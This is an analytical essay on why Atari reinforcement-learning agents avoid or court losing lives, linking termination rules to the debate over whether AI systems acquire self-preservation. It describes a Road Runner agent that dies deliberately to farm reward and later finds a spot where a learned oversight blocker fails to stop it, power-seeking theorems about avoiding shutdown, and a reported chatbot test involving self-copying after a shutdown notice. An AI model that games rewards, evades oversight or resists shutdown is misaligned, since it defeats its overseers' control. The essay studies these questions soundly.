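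This result supports the claim that a terminal state makes an exploring agent too cautious, although it concerns game over rather than the loss of a single life. It is better evidence than the much-cited scores for Montezuma's Revenge under the two termination rules, which contradict one another. It doesn't establish that caution was the cause, because Burda and colleagues measured rooms and points, not how often the agents attempted dangerous passages or died. Agents without a terminal state might also have explored further because their value estimates behaved differently near the end of a game.

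When Burda and colleagues added the game score back in, they kept game over terminal for the score and not for the bonus. The reason is that an agent whose score carried on across games could find a reward near the start, get a game over on purpose, collect the reward again and repeat this for ever. They therefore gave the network two separate value estimates, $V_E$ for the game score and $V_I$ for the intrinsic reward, and added them:

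$$V = V_E + V_I$$

At game over, the target for $V_E$ contains no future reward, while the target for $V_I$ includes the value of starting again. Training therefore discourages the agent from losing future score, but game over doesn't cut off the intrinsic reward it can expect from later games.

With this combination, the agents again found more rooms than agents that treated game over as terminal for both kinds of reward, but the difference was smaller and the two groups' average scores were about the same. Burda and colleagues think the game score helped to preserve useful behaviour in both groups. So whether game over is terminal matters most when an agent has few other signals to learn from.

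### Agents that seek out danger

An agent that earns reward for novelty can also earn it by dying. Burda and colleagues plot the exploration bonus over one game of Montezuma's Revenge in which the agent passed through 17 rooms. The bonus spikes at notable events. Four of the marked events are lost lives, and others are narrow escapes from enemies. Losing a life is fairly rare compared with walking along a platform, so the predictor's error, which sets the bonus, is larger.

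Once these agents had collected all the points they knew how to get reliably, they also often kept interacting with dangerous objects, which the paper calls "dancing with skulls". They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Similar behaviour appeared in Pitfall!. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous positions stay novel because they are hard to get into and so are rare in the agent's experience.

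These agents could gain little new from the score, no flag marked a lost life, and the remaining reward was higher near danger than away from it. They became good at surviving next to a skull but had no tendency to keep away from one. Such an agent goes where its predictor makes errors, so there is no need to attribute its narrow escapes to a strong wish to live, or the time it spends near skulls to the opposite.

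Seeking novelty encourages a curious agent to stay alive in Breakout, because game over returns it to the familiar full wall of bricks. Much the same motive encourages risk-taking in Montezuma's Revenge, where the familiar places include the safe ones.

### Lives as a cost of travel in Go-Explore

An exploration method can also ignore lost lives. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of algorithms called Go-Explore. The program keeps an archive of places it has reached. It picks one, goes back to it, explores from there and adds any new places it finds. In the simplest version, it returns by restoring a saved emulator state and explores with up to 100 random actions, so this stage has no trained agent that could learn to avoid dying.

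The program needs a rule for when two situations count as the same place. In one version for Montezuma's Revenge, a place is defined by the level, the room, the player's position and the keys the player is holding, but not by the number of lives left. If the program finds a second route to a known place, it keeps the better one, such as the one with the higher score or the shorter one. It therefore doesn't penalize a route for losing a life, and if that route is shorter, it replaces the safer one. In Pitfall!, where a player who dies reappears at the left edge of the screen, a death can even be a shortcut. Only the last life is treated differently, because losing it ends the episode. The design allows routes to lose lives in this way, but one can't tell from the scores how often the stored routes did so.

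Another version, policy-based Go-Explore, trains an agent to travel to places in the archive instead of restoring saved states. In addition to rewards from the game, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching each successive stage of a stored route and 3 for reaching the end. In Pitfall!, its episodes ended only when it had lost all its lives, but in Montezuma's Revenge they ended at the first death.

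Ecoffet and colleagues say that they made this exception for Montezuma's Revenge to work around a bug in ALE, not to make the agent more careful. It still penalises every death in that game, because an agent that dies loses all the rewards for the rest of its route, while the agent in Pitfall! can lose a life and go on collecting. The agents averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall!, both far above the average human, but these scores don't measure the effect of the difference in termination. If the agent in Montezuma's Revenge turned out to be more careful with its lives, the workaround would be enough to explain it.

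Ecoffet and colleagues also trained an agent that could survive for an extremely long time, even though losing a life did not end an episode. They used stored routes as demonstrations to train agents that could cope with sticky actions, and ended episodes only when all lives were gone, even in Montezuma's Revenge. Games normally stopped after 400,000 frames, or just under two hours. When the researchers removed that limit, one agent frequently passed 40 million points after 12.5 million frames, or about 58 hours of play. To last that long, an agent has to lose lives very rarely or win them back.

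So an agent can learn to stay alive without an end-of-episode flag at every lost life. But other factors helped this agent. Game over was still terminal, the score kept growing for as long as the agent played, and the demonstrations had already led it past the obstacles. Its discount factor was 0.999, high enough to make even early lives worth protecting.

### Dying for points in Road Runner

In Road Runner, agents lose lives deliberately. The player scores by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote, and loses lives mainly by touching him, which is easy to avoid on Level 1 by running away. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a "score exploit" in which the agent dies at a precise moment near the end of Level 1, and the game makes it repeat part of the level. Since the agent hasn't yet mastered Level 2, it scores more by replaying Level 1 than by going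 on.

The exploit arises because the rewards after a death can be worth more than the rewards from playing on. Suppose an agent earns 0.02 points per decision on Level 2, where it plays badly, and 0.1 on Level 1. With γ at 0.99, going on to Level 2 is worth at most 2. Dying, waiting 30 decisions and then playing Level 1 for 100 decisions is worth about 4.69, not counting later rewards. With life-loss termination, the same death would be worth 0, so the agent would go on to Level 2.

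For this reason, the agents that discovered the exploit almost certainly trained without a terminal flag at each lost life. Saunders and colleagues don't say whether losing a life ended the episode for their Road Runner agent, which used A3C. They do say that it ended the episode for their Space Invaders agent, which used DQN, while the game continued in the emulator.

In this exploit, losing a life does not end the episode, so training does not set the value of the next life to zero. A well-timed death also raises the score, whereas in Breakout the score rewards survival. The only remaining deterrent is the limited supply of lives, which has little effect on an agent that discounts the distant future. Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum that a human player would never get stuck in. A person would accept a few poor attempts at Level 2 in order to get better at it, but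 the agent gets little practice there, so Level 2 stays unrewarding.

The study tested whether human oversight could prevent such deaths. For about four and a half hours, a person watched the agent play and blocked any action that was about to cost it a life on Level 1. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking. The agent rarely died at first, but after 16 million frames its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. It had found a new version of the exploit, in which it ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The blocking network presumably didn't detect the danger in such an unusual position.

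This case is good evidence that the deaths were not simply mistakes. The death rate had jumped several times before, and each time the agent's reward fell, as one would expect if it were playing badly. After the agent discovered the corner, it died often because dying increased its reward. Comparing deaths with reward is a simple way to test whether an agent is dying by mistake or as a strategy, but most studies of Atari agents don't report enough data to do it.

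Saunders and colleagues report that, without oversight, their Road Runner agent lost a life on Level 1 about 5 times in every 1,000 frames. The average fell to 2 with the first blocking network, and to 0.1 after the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the network's training examples. The rate of 5 includes both deliberate deaths and deaths from poor play, and Saunders and colleagues say their agents without oversight never became good enough to learn to avoid dying where that would have earned more reward. They didn't compare termination rules, and none of the other studies described here counted the lives lost by the same agent with and without life-loss termination. That comparison would settle how much the rule adds to death aversion.

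Another experiment discouraged death by penalising it directly. Nobody blocked the agent after the period of human oversight, but each death on Level 1 carried a penalty larger than the total reward the agent could expect from a whole episode, so dying could never be worth it. The agent died far less often than one without oversight, but its death rate did not appear to be falling to zero, and at random times it got stuck in a way of playing that killed it quickly.

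Saunders and colleagues traced the cause of such relapses in Pong, where they had made the bottom of the screen a forbidden zone. An agent that had learned to stay out still tried to enter the zone in about 1% of episodes. The rate fell to about 0.3% when they stopped the agent's learning, and to zero when they also made it always choose its preferred action. They conclude that the agent kept forgetting. Once it avoided the zone reliably, it had no recent experience of the penalty, so its estimates drifted and it had to enter again to relearn how bad the zone was.

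An agent's avoidance of death could fade in the same way if it seldom dies. DQN has some protection because its replay memory keeps old deaths for up to a million frames, but A3C has no such memory. If avoidance does fade, a lapse by an otherwise careful agent would not mean that it had learned to gain reward by dying.

### Telling a model what a lost life means

The agents discussed so far learned about death by dying many thousands of times. A vision-language model can instead learn the rules from a few sentences of instructions. In the *AtariBench* test on Phoenix, the researchers warned Gemini 2.5 Flash that avoiding bombs was the top priority and that the game would end after three lost lives. The model's score rose, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

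The researchers also sampled 100 of the model's written explanations of its moves under each set of instructions and sorted them by whether the model was mainly trying to score or to survive. They did the same for a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model and instructions | Mainly scoring | Mainly surviving | Neutral | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, usual instructions | 76 | 19 | 5 | 177.9 |
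| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with warning | 68 | 25 | 7 | 195.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, usual instructions | 59 | 34 | 7 | 239.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with warning | 80 | 16 | 4 | 243.8 |

*AtariBench* describes the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a shift towards survival, but explanations about survival rose only from 19 in 100 to 25, and a difference of that size would often arise by chance between two samples of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed more, and in the opposite direction. After a warning to put survival first, the number of its explanations about survival fell from 34 to 16. *AtariBench* doesn't comment on this drop, though chance would seldom produce one so large if the explanations were independent of one another.

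The experiment is weak evidence that a warning makes models more careful, because a model's explanation of a move may not reflect how it chose the move, and the researchers report no count of lives lost. The warning also combines a fact about the game with an order, so even a clear effect would not show whether the models reasoned from the limited number of lives or just followed the order.

The causes of avoidance here have little in common with those in DQN. The benchmark doesn't train the model, so there is no learning target for a terminal flag to reduce. Any caution has to come from the instructions, from what the model learned about games before the test, or from messages during play. In the standard set-up, the model receives a message that a new life has begun whenever it loses one.

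That message can help for reasons unrelated to avoiding death. In Breakout, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.3 points with messages about rewards and lost lives and 1.5 without them. The explanations suggest that without the message, the model sometimes failed to detect that it had to serve a new ball, so the game stood still.

The benchmark no longer runs each game until game over, because a sentence about survival could change how long a game lasted and therefore the score. Each test now lasts 30 seconds, and if the model loses all its lives, the game restarts at once and the clock keeps running. At game over, the model therefore loses only what it would have earned by continuing from its old position instead of a new one, as was also the case for Burda and colleagues' curious agents.

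## How much of the death aversion was built in by the designers?

Burda and colleagues' curiosity-driven agents avoided dying even though their training never marked a death as the end of an episode, while DQN learned to avoid it from training that marked every lost life that way. Both results bear on a dispute that began before anyone had trained a deep network on Atari games, over whether almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to keep itself running or whether a machine will have a drive to survive only if somebody builds it in.

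### A means to any goal, or an instinct

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", including self-protection. By "drives" he meant tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He opened by arguing that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless it were designed very carefully.

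The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the argument its usual illustration in his 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* A robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it is dead, so it has an incentive to disable its own off switch. Russell writes that this wish to go on existing follows from having any purpose at all, and is neither innate nor introduced by humans. *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper he co-authored, likewise traces self-preservation to maximising expected utility rather than to a built-in instinct.

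The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun took the opposite view in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argued that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it. AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence is "decoupled" from survival and can serve whatever goals people set. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on AI and natural selection, presents this as the optimists' standard reason for rejecting the comparison with humans.

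Russell answered them in a public discussion, published as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a small Markov decision process in which the agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal solution includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the agent a survival instinct. Zador objected that the plan would be a bad one because real humans would retaliate. LeCun accepted that self-preservation could arise as a subgoal but thought it would be easy to manage. He argued that it would disappear once the robot had delivered the coffee, that designers would add safeguards to the objective, and that instrumental subgoals (things pursued only as a means to something else) are "much weaker drives of behavior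 than hardwired objectives".

By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed more about how strong the subgoal is and how long it lasts than about whether it exists. Atari agents could help answer these questions about behaviour.

The dispute continues in recent writing about AI. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, when asked whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct, answered with the argument from subgoals. The article also describes a test in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then showed it an email that announced its shutdown and explained how it could copy itself to another server. As with the life-loss flag, one can ask how much of the resulting behaviour came from the designers. On the other side, Boudry's *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real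 AIs Don’t)* (2026) contrasts the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* with existing AI systems.

Atari agents play almost no part in these arguments. Omohundro wrote before ALE existed, and such agents do not appear in Russell's article, Zador and LeCun's reply, or the discussion that followed. The exception is a mathematical paper that uses Pac-Man as an example.

### How Pac-Man dies in the theory

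*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) sets out to prove a version of the claim that most goals favour survival. It keeps the maze and ghosts of Pac-Man, but instead of the game's score it considers every reward function that assigns a number to each state of the game. The agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future, so only the states it ends up in over the long run matter.

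In the example, a ghost waits to the left. If the player goes left, it dies, and the game stays on a "game over" screen for ever. If it goes another way, it can end up in any of thousands of other states. When a reward function makes the game-over screen the best place to end up, swapping that screen's reward with that of some other final state produces a reward function under which the agent should stay alive. Every reward function that favours dying therefore has at least one counterpart that favours living, and usually many.

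*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a smaller version. The player can die to the ghost, get a cherry or get an apple, and rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Dying gets the 10 in two of them, so the player should stay alive in the other four. With a thousand final states besides death, dying would be best in only one of every 1,001 arrangements.

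The result is useful to Russell's side because none of these reward functions includes survival. But the result depends heavily on how the model treats death. In the example, a single touch from a ghost ends the game for good, which is accurate only for a player on its last life. For a player with lives in reserve, this is the same simplification DQN's programmers made when they flagged every lost life as terminal.

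Suppose the player loses a life and respawns. Nearly every state it can then reach was also reachable before, since a player with three lives can always lose one later. Dying now reduces long-run reward only if the best final state requires the lost life, which would rarely be true under a reward function based on pellets or position. Now suppose the game restarts after the last life, as it does in training. Every state is then reachable from every other, so the best achievable average reward is the same from every state, and an agent that maximizes only that average gains nothing by avoiding the ghost.

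Turner and colleagues say that their argument about shutdown applies where a terminal state represents shutdown. As a real example of the general idea, they cite Burda and colleagues for the claim that avoiding virtual death in Atari games helps both to complete the game and to satisfy curiosity. But the curious agents in that work had no terminal state, so the theorem about Pac-Man doesn't cover them. They avoided game over because it sent them back to a familiar place, and the time spent there mattered because they discounted the future. They support Russell's side better than Pac-Man does, because nobody had marked any death as final.

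"Terminal" also has a different meaning in the theorem. There, the game-over screen has its own reward, like any other state, and the agent keeps collecting it forever. Subtracting 10 from every reward, including the one for game over, would therefore not change which actions are best. In DQN's learning target, the value of a terminal state is fixed at zero, so if all the other rewards are negative, dying is always the best option, not just once in 1,001 times. The theorem therefore can't explain why the sign of the reward affects Atari agents so much.

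Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can enter but never leave. Each state could stand for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers can solve the shutdown problem by building a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and one shutdown state, in which case counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

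Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the reward function it has, not on rearrangements of it. This objection is especially strong for Atari, where researchers know the reward function. It is the score, usually clipped. Anyone who wants to know why a DQN agent returns the ball can look at what happens to that reward after a dropped ball, and the share of imaginary reward functions that would have favoured the same move adds little. (Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function and so don't pick one at random.)

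### The case that researchers built it in

If marking a lost life as the end of an episode teaches a DQN agent to avoid losing a life "at all costs", as Roderick and colleagues put it, then an agent that protects its lives is doing what its programmers trained it to do. It would be wrong to call this spontaneous self-preservation.

The size of the effect supports this reading. In the example game with a discount factor of 0.99, the flag makes the loss from the first of five deaths about 83 times as large. The agent's Q-values are also consistent with this reading. Roderick and colleagues compared two networks from late in training, one that played well and one that played badly, on the same two Breakout screens. On the first screen, the ball was far enough away that no action could lose it. The Q-values of the different actions were very similar, and the two networks chose differently. On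 the second, only a move to the left would save the ball, and the Q-values were much further apart. So the agent's clearest preferences appear just before an event that the programmers had flagged. But there is no matching chart for an agent trained without the flag, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap the flag produced.

They also warn that the flag gives DQN strong extra information that other settings may lack, such as real-world robotics and more open-ended video games. This matters when generalising from Atari, because a machine outside the laboratory wouldn't have a programmer marking each of its near-disasters as final.

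The same argument can also apply to agents trained without the life-loss flag. Researchers still assign a value of zero to game over, and the makers of the games chose scores that mostly go up. Martin and colleagues' theorem and Kostrikov and colleagues' one-legged robot suggest that these two choices are enough to make an agent avoid an ending. On this view, people built in every example of self-preservation in Atari research, though their role is harder to see when the flag is absent.

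### The case that the agent still had to find it

The best argument that the designers did not build in a survival instinct is that the flag adds no reward for being alive. It only removes the future reward the agent expected, so its effect depends entirely on the score. A programmer who wanted a survival instinct would have added a bonus for staying alive or a fixed penalty for dying, either of which would work regardless of the score. With the flag, avoiding death matters only as a means to points. This is very close to Russell's example of a robot that has no survival instinct but wants to fetch coffee.

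The flag also contains no information about how to stay alive. It marks the step on which the ball is lost, when it is too late for the agent to act. The agent has to learn that it misses the ball when the paddle is in the wrong place, and that the paddle is there because of moves it made half a second earlier. The designers programmed none of this, and an untrained network with the same flag misses the ball.

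Agents without the flag also avoid dying. Ecoffet and colleagues left an agent running in Montezuma's Revenge, and it survived for the equivalent of 58 hours of play, even though an episode ended only when it lost all its lives.

The reply works better for game over than for a lost life. Russell's argument starts from a true premise, that a dead robot can't fetch coffee. Game over likewise ends the agent's chance to score, but losing a life with four in reserve does not. An agent that avoids losing its first ball because of the flag is still doing so for the sake of points, but it learned this behaviour under a false premise that its programmers supplied when they chose to treat an early death as final.

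A defender of the flag could answer that discounting also distorts training, since it leaves out most of the effect of a lost life on the final score, and that the flag partly corrects this. That is a fair defence of the training method, but the resulting caution still depends just as much on the programmers' choices, because they also chose the discount factor.

### Five sources of death aversion

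The designers include both the games' makers, who decided in the 1970s and 1980s what a lost life would do, and the researchers, who decided decades later how the learning algorithm would treat it. The table lists five contributors to death aversion separately.

| Source | Who chose it | What removing it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Flag at every lost life | The researchers who set up the training | The agent takes more risks with spare lives, especially if it heavily discounts the future. Its behaviour on a visible last life hardly changes. |
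| Zero value after game over | The researchers, following the game's own ending | The last death costs only what the agent loses by restarting. |
| Mostly positive rewards | The game's makers, who designed the score. Clipping keeps the signs. | With rewards of zero, dying costs nothing. With negative rewards, the agent does better by dying if death leads to an ending. |
| The game's own costs, such as pauses and lost progress | The game's makers | A death with lives in reserve costs little more than the life itself. |
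| Learning | The researchers chose the algorithm, but nobody chose the particular moves | The agent survives no better than an untrained one. |

Learning differs from the other four because it doesn't add a disadvantage to dying. It only lets the agent respond to disadvantages that already exist. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a player in Montezuma's Revenge that will die unless it immediately climbs down a ladder. Four of its five possible actions are fatal, so a program that chooses among them without regard to their consequences will usually die. But most of the outcomes the player might want require it to be alive, so a program that chooses by outcome will usually climb down. Learning moves an agent from the first kind of program towards the second.

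They add that DQN explores so poorly in that game that it never leaves the first room, whatever rewards researchers attach to the items in the maze. Go-Explore probably could respond to changes in those rewards. If they are right, weak agents should show less of the survival tendency that the theory predicts, because they lack ability and not because they have different goals.

The other four sources interact, so none has a fixed percentage share. In the example game, with a pause of 30 decisions after each death, the agent loses 6.69 from the first of five deaths while the flag is on. If the programmer removes the flag, the loss falls to 2.32. If the game also restarts after the last life, with the same pause and no terminal state, the agent loses 2.31 from every death. Removing the pause as well brings the loss to zero.

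The contribution of each source depends on the order in which they are removed. Removing the pause while the flag is still on changes nothing, because the agent counts no reward after a flagged death, so a delay there has no effect. Removing the flag afterwards lowers the death aversion from 6.69 to 0.08. The flag therefore accounts for 4.37 of the aversion if it is removed before the pause and 6.61 if it is removed after. The pause accounts for 2.31 if it is removed after the flag and for none if it is removed before.

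The sign of the reward interacts even more strongly with the flag. If the agent earned no reward, dying would not reduce its return under any rule. It is therefore correct to attribute all of the aversion to positive rewards, and also correct to attribute nearly all of it to the flag. How much the designers built in can be determined only after specifying the alternative design used for comparison.

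### Does the flag make the evidence worthless?

Some critics of the Atari evidence might reason that since researchers designed the flag in, the aversion of flagged agents tells us nothing. This is right about one question. Suppose we want to know whether an agent would learn to protect its early lives from the game's real consequences alone. Say that a flagged agent would avoid dying with a probability of 95% if the real consequences are enough, and 90% if they aren't, because the flag makes up the difference. Seeing such an agent avoid death then multiplies the odds that the real consequences suffice by only 1.06. If an agent trained without the flag would avoid dying with a probability of 90% in one case and 20% in the other, the same observation would multiply the odds by 4.5. (The percentages are invented.)

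But the flagged agents still show that an ordinary learning algorithm that receives points and an ending will find ways to put off the ending. It does this from pixels, in games with very different dangers, without being told what the dangers are. Omohundro's and Russell's arguments depend on this, and it wasn't obvious before anyone had tried it.

The inference also fails because the flag can be enough to cause death aversion without being the only cause. An agent that would have avoided dying anyway looks the same as one that needed the flag. Telling them apart requires training without the flag, and agents trained that way suggest that the answer varies by game. Curiosity-driven agents stayed alive in Breakout, but agents in Road Runner died on purpose because replaying the first level earned more reward.

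Zador and LeCun's argument has a similar problem. Without natural selection, a machine could still acquire a survival instinct through training in which staying alive leads to more reward, since such training also strengthens whatever behaviour keeps the agent going. DQN's network did not evolve, but it still learned to return the ball. Their claim holds up better if "instinct" means a drive to survive that persists when survival no longer helps with anything else, because nothing in DQN's training target would directly create such a drive.

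### Do agents that avoid dying value survival?

An agent's avoidance of death does not show that it values survival in the sense people usually mean, which is that survival is among the things it is trying to achieve. A DQN agent does value survival in the technical sense, because it has higher Q-values for positions where it is likely to keep its life, just as it does for positions near a scoring opportunity.

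An agent's avoidance of death can't by itself establish that the designers built in an aversion to it. Turner and Tadepalli's Pac-Man example includes a program that has no goal, ignores reward and picks one of three outcomes at random. It still avoids the ghost two times in three, because Pac-Man is alive in two of the three outcomes.

A better test is to separate survival from reward and see which one the agent follows. The Road Runner agents followed the reward, and so did Kobayashi's simulated pendulum, which fell almost at once when every step carried a penalty. These results suggest that survival was only a means to reward, and they agree with LeCun's remark that the robot's interest in self-preservation ends when the coffee arrives. The agent that practised Montezuma's Revenge from human starting points fetched the key but did not try to avoid the monsters, much as LeCun would predict.

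LeCun's other claim, that subgoals are weak compared with hardwired objectives, holds only under some conditions. The life-loss flag is the closest thing in Atari training to a hardwired deterrent, though it isn't an objective. In the example game, the flag far outweighs the real consequences of a first death when the discount factor is 0.99, but at 0.999 it only about doubles what the agent loses by dying. The subgoal of staying alive was weak at 0.99 because the agent gave little weight to the future. A designer who wants an agent to plan ahead will raise the discount factor, which makes the subgoal stronger.

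The example game also illustrates Thorstad's distinction between claiming that something would help an agent reach its goal and claiming that the agent will pursue it. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent trained until game over would risk a life worth 20 points for one extra point. Survival would help the agent reach its goal, but the agent barely pursues it. Much of the argument from coffee-fetching robots relies on an unstated step from the first claim to the second.

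In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli caution that a reward function may not describe what a trained agent pursues. Reward changes the network during training, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will keep pursuing reward in new situations. Thorstad cites an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it ignored the chests and collected keys, because it had learned to treat the keys as the goal.

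The same could happen with survival. Throughout DQN's training in Breakout, keeping the ball in play and earning points go together, so we can't tell from the score which of them the network has learned to bring about. If a researcher froze a trained network and then changed the game so that every dropped ball earned 100 points, the network would almost certainly keep returning the ball, because its weights could no longer change. That wouldn't prove that it values survival either, because it might have learned only to keep the paddle under the ball. Thorstad doubts that errors like the one with the keys will grow into anything drastic in more capable systems, and he notes that many of the known examples come from very simple ones. His reassurance doesn't apply to DQN, because DQN is one of those simple systems.

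### An experiment to separate the causes

An experiment could answer this question much better than the existing mix of remarks and scores. It would test every combination of termination rule and reward sign, and count how many lives each agent loses. The main comparison would be between the two usual rules, ending the episode at each lost life and ending it only at game over. A third condition with no terminal state, as in Burda and colleagues' work, would isolate the effect of setting the value of game over to zero.

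The program would ignore the score and give a constant reward of 0.1, zero or -0.1 per decision. Reversing the score would not work because in Breakout it would penalize each broken brick, and the agent would stop returning the ball under every termination rule, for reasons unrelated to how episodes end. The program would also skip the pause after each death, at least at first. The example game gives the following predictions for how much an agent loses by its first death out of five, assuming it can read the life counter. Negative numbers are gains.

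| Reward per decision | Life-loss termination | Game-over termination | No terminal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.69 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| -0.1 | -6.69 | -0.08 | 0 |

The main difficulty is distinguishing indifference to dying from lack of skill, since an agent that often dies may be trying to stay alive and failing. The test should therefore start from saved positions in which living and dying are both easy. In Pitfall!, for example, the player could stand in a safe spot a few steps from a tar pit. All the agents would have the same image-processing layers, copied from a network that already plays the game, and only the layers that compute Q-values would start untrained. After the test, each agent would get the same brief extra training with a bonus for staying alive. If they all then survived equally well, their earlier deaths were not due to a lack of skill.

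The researchers would need to repeat the test with the life counter hidden, which should make early deaths reduce the agent's return more under game-over termination when rewards are positive. They should also repeat it with a discount factor of 0.999, and with the pauses switched back on but no reward given during them, which would measure how much the game itself penalizes death. A version with the normal score would show whether the pattern holds in ordinary play. These tests would not take much computing by current standards. Nine conditions with ten runs each make 90 runs, and at Clark and colleagues' speed of under 12 hours per run, one desktop computer could finish in about 45 days.

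In the row with positive rewards, comparing agents trained with the flag on and off would show how much caution the flag adds. Any caution that remained with the flag off would have to come from game over, the game itself or the way the network generalises. In the row with zero rewards, an agent that still avoided the tar pit more than an untrained one would surprise both sides, because survival would serve no goal and there would be no penalty to escape.

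The row with negative rewards would directly test Roderick and colleagues' reading. If the flag taught agents to avoid death no matter what, flagged agents would stay out of the pit even when every further step brought a negative reward. The learning target implies that they would walk straight into it.
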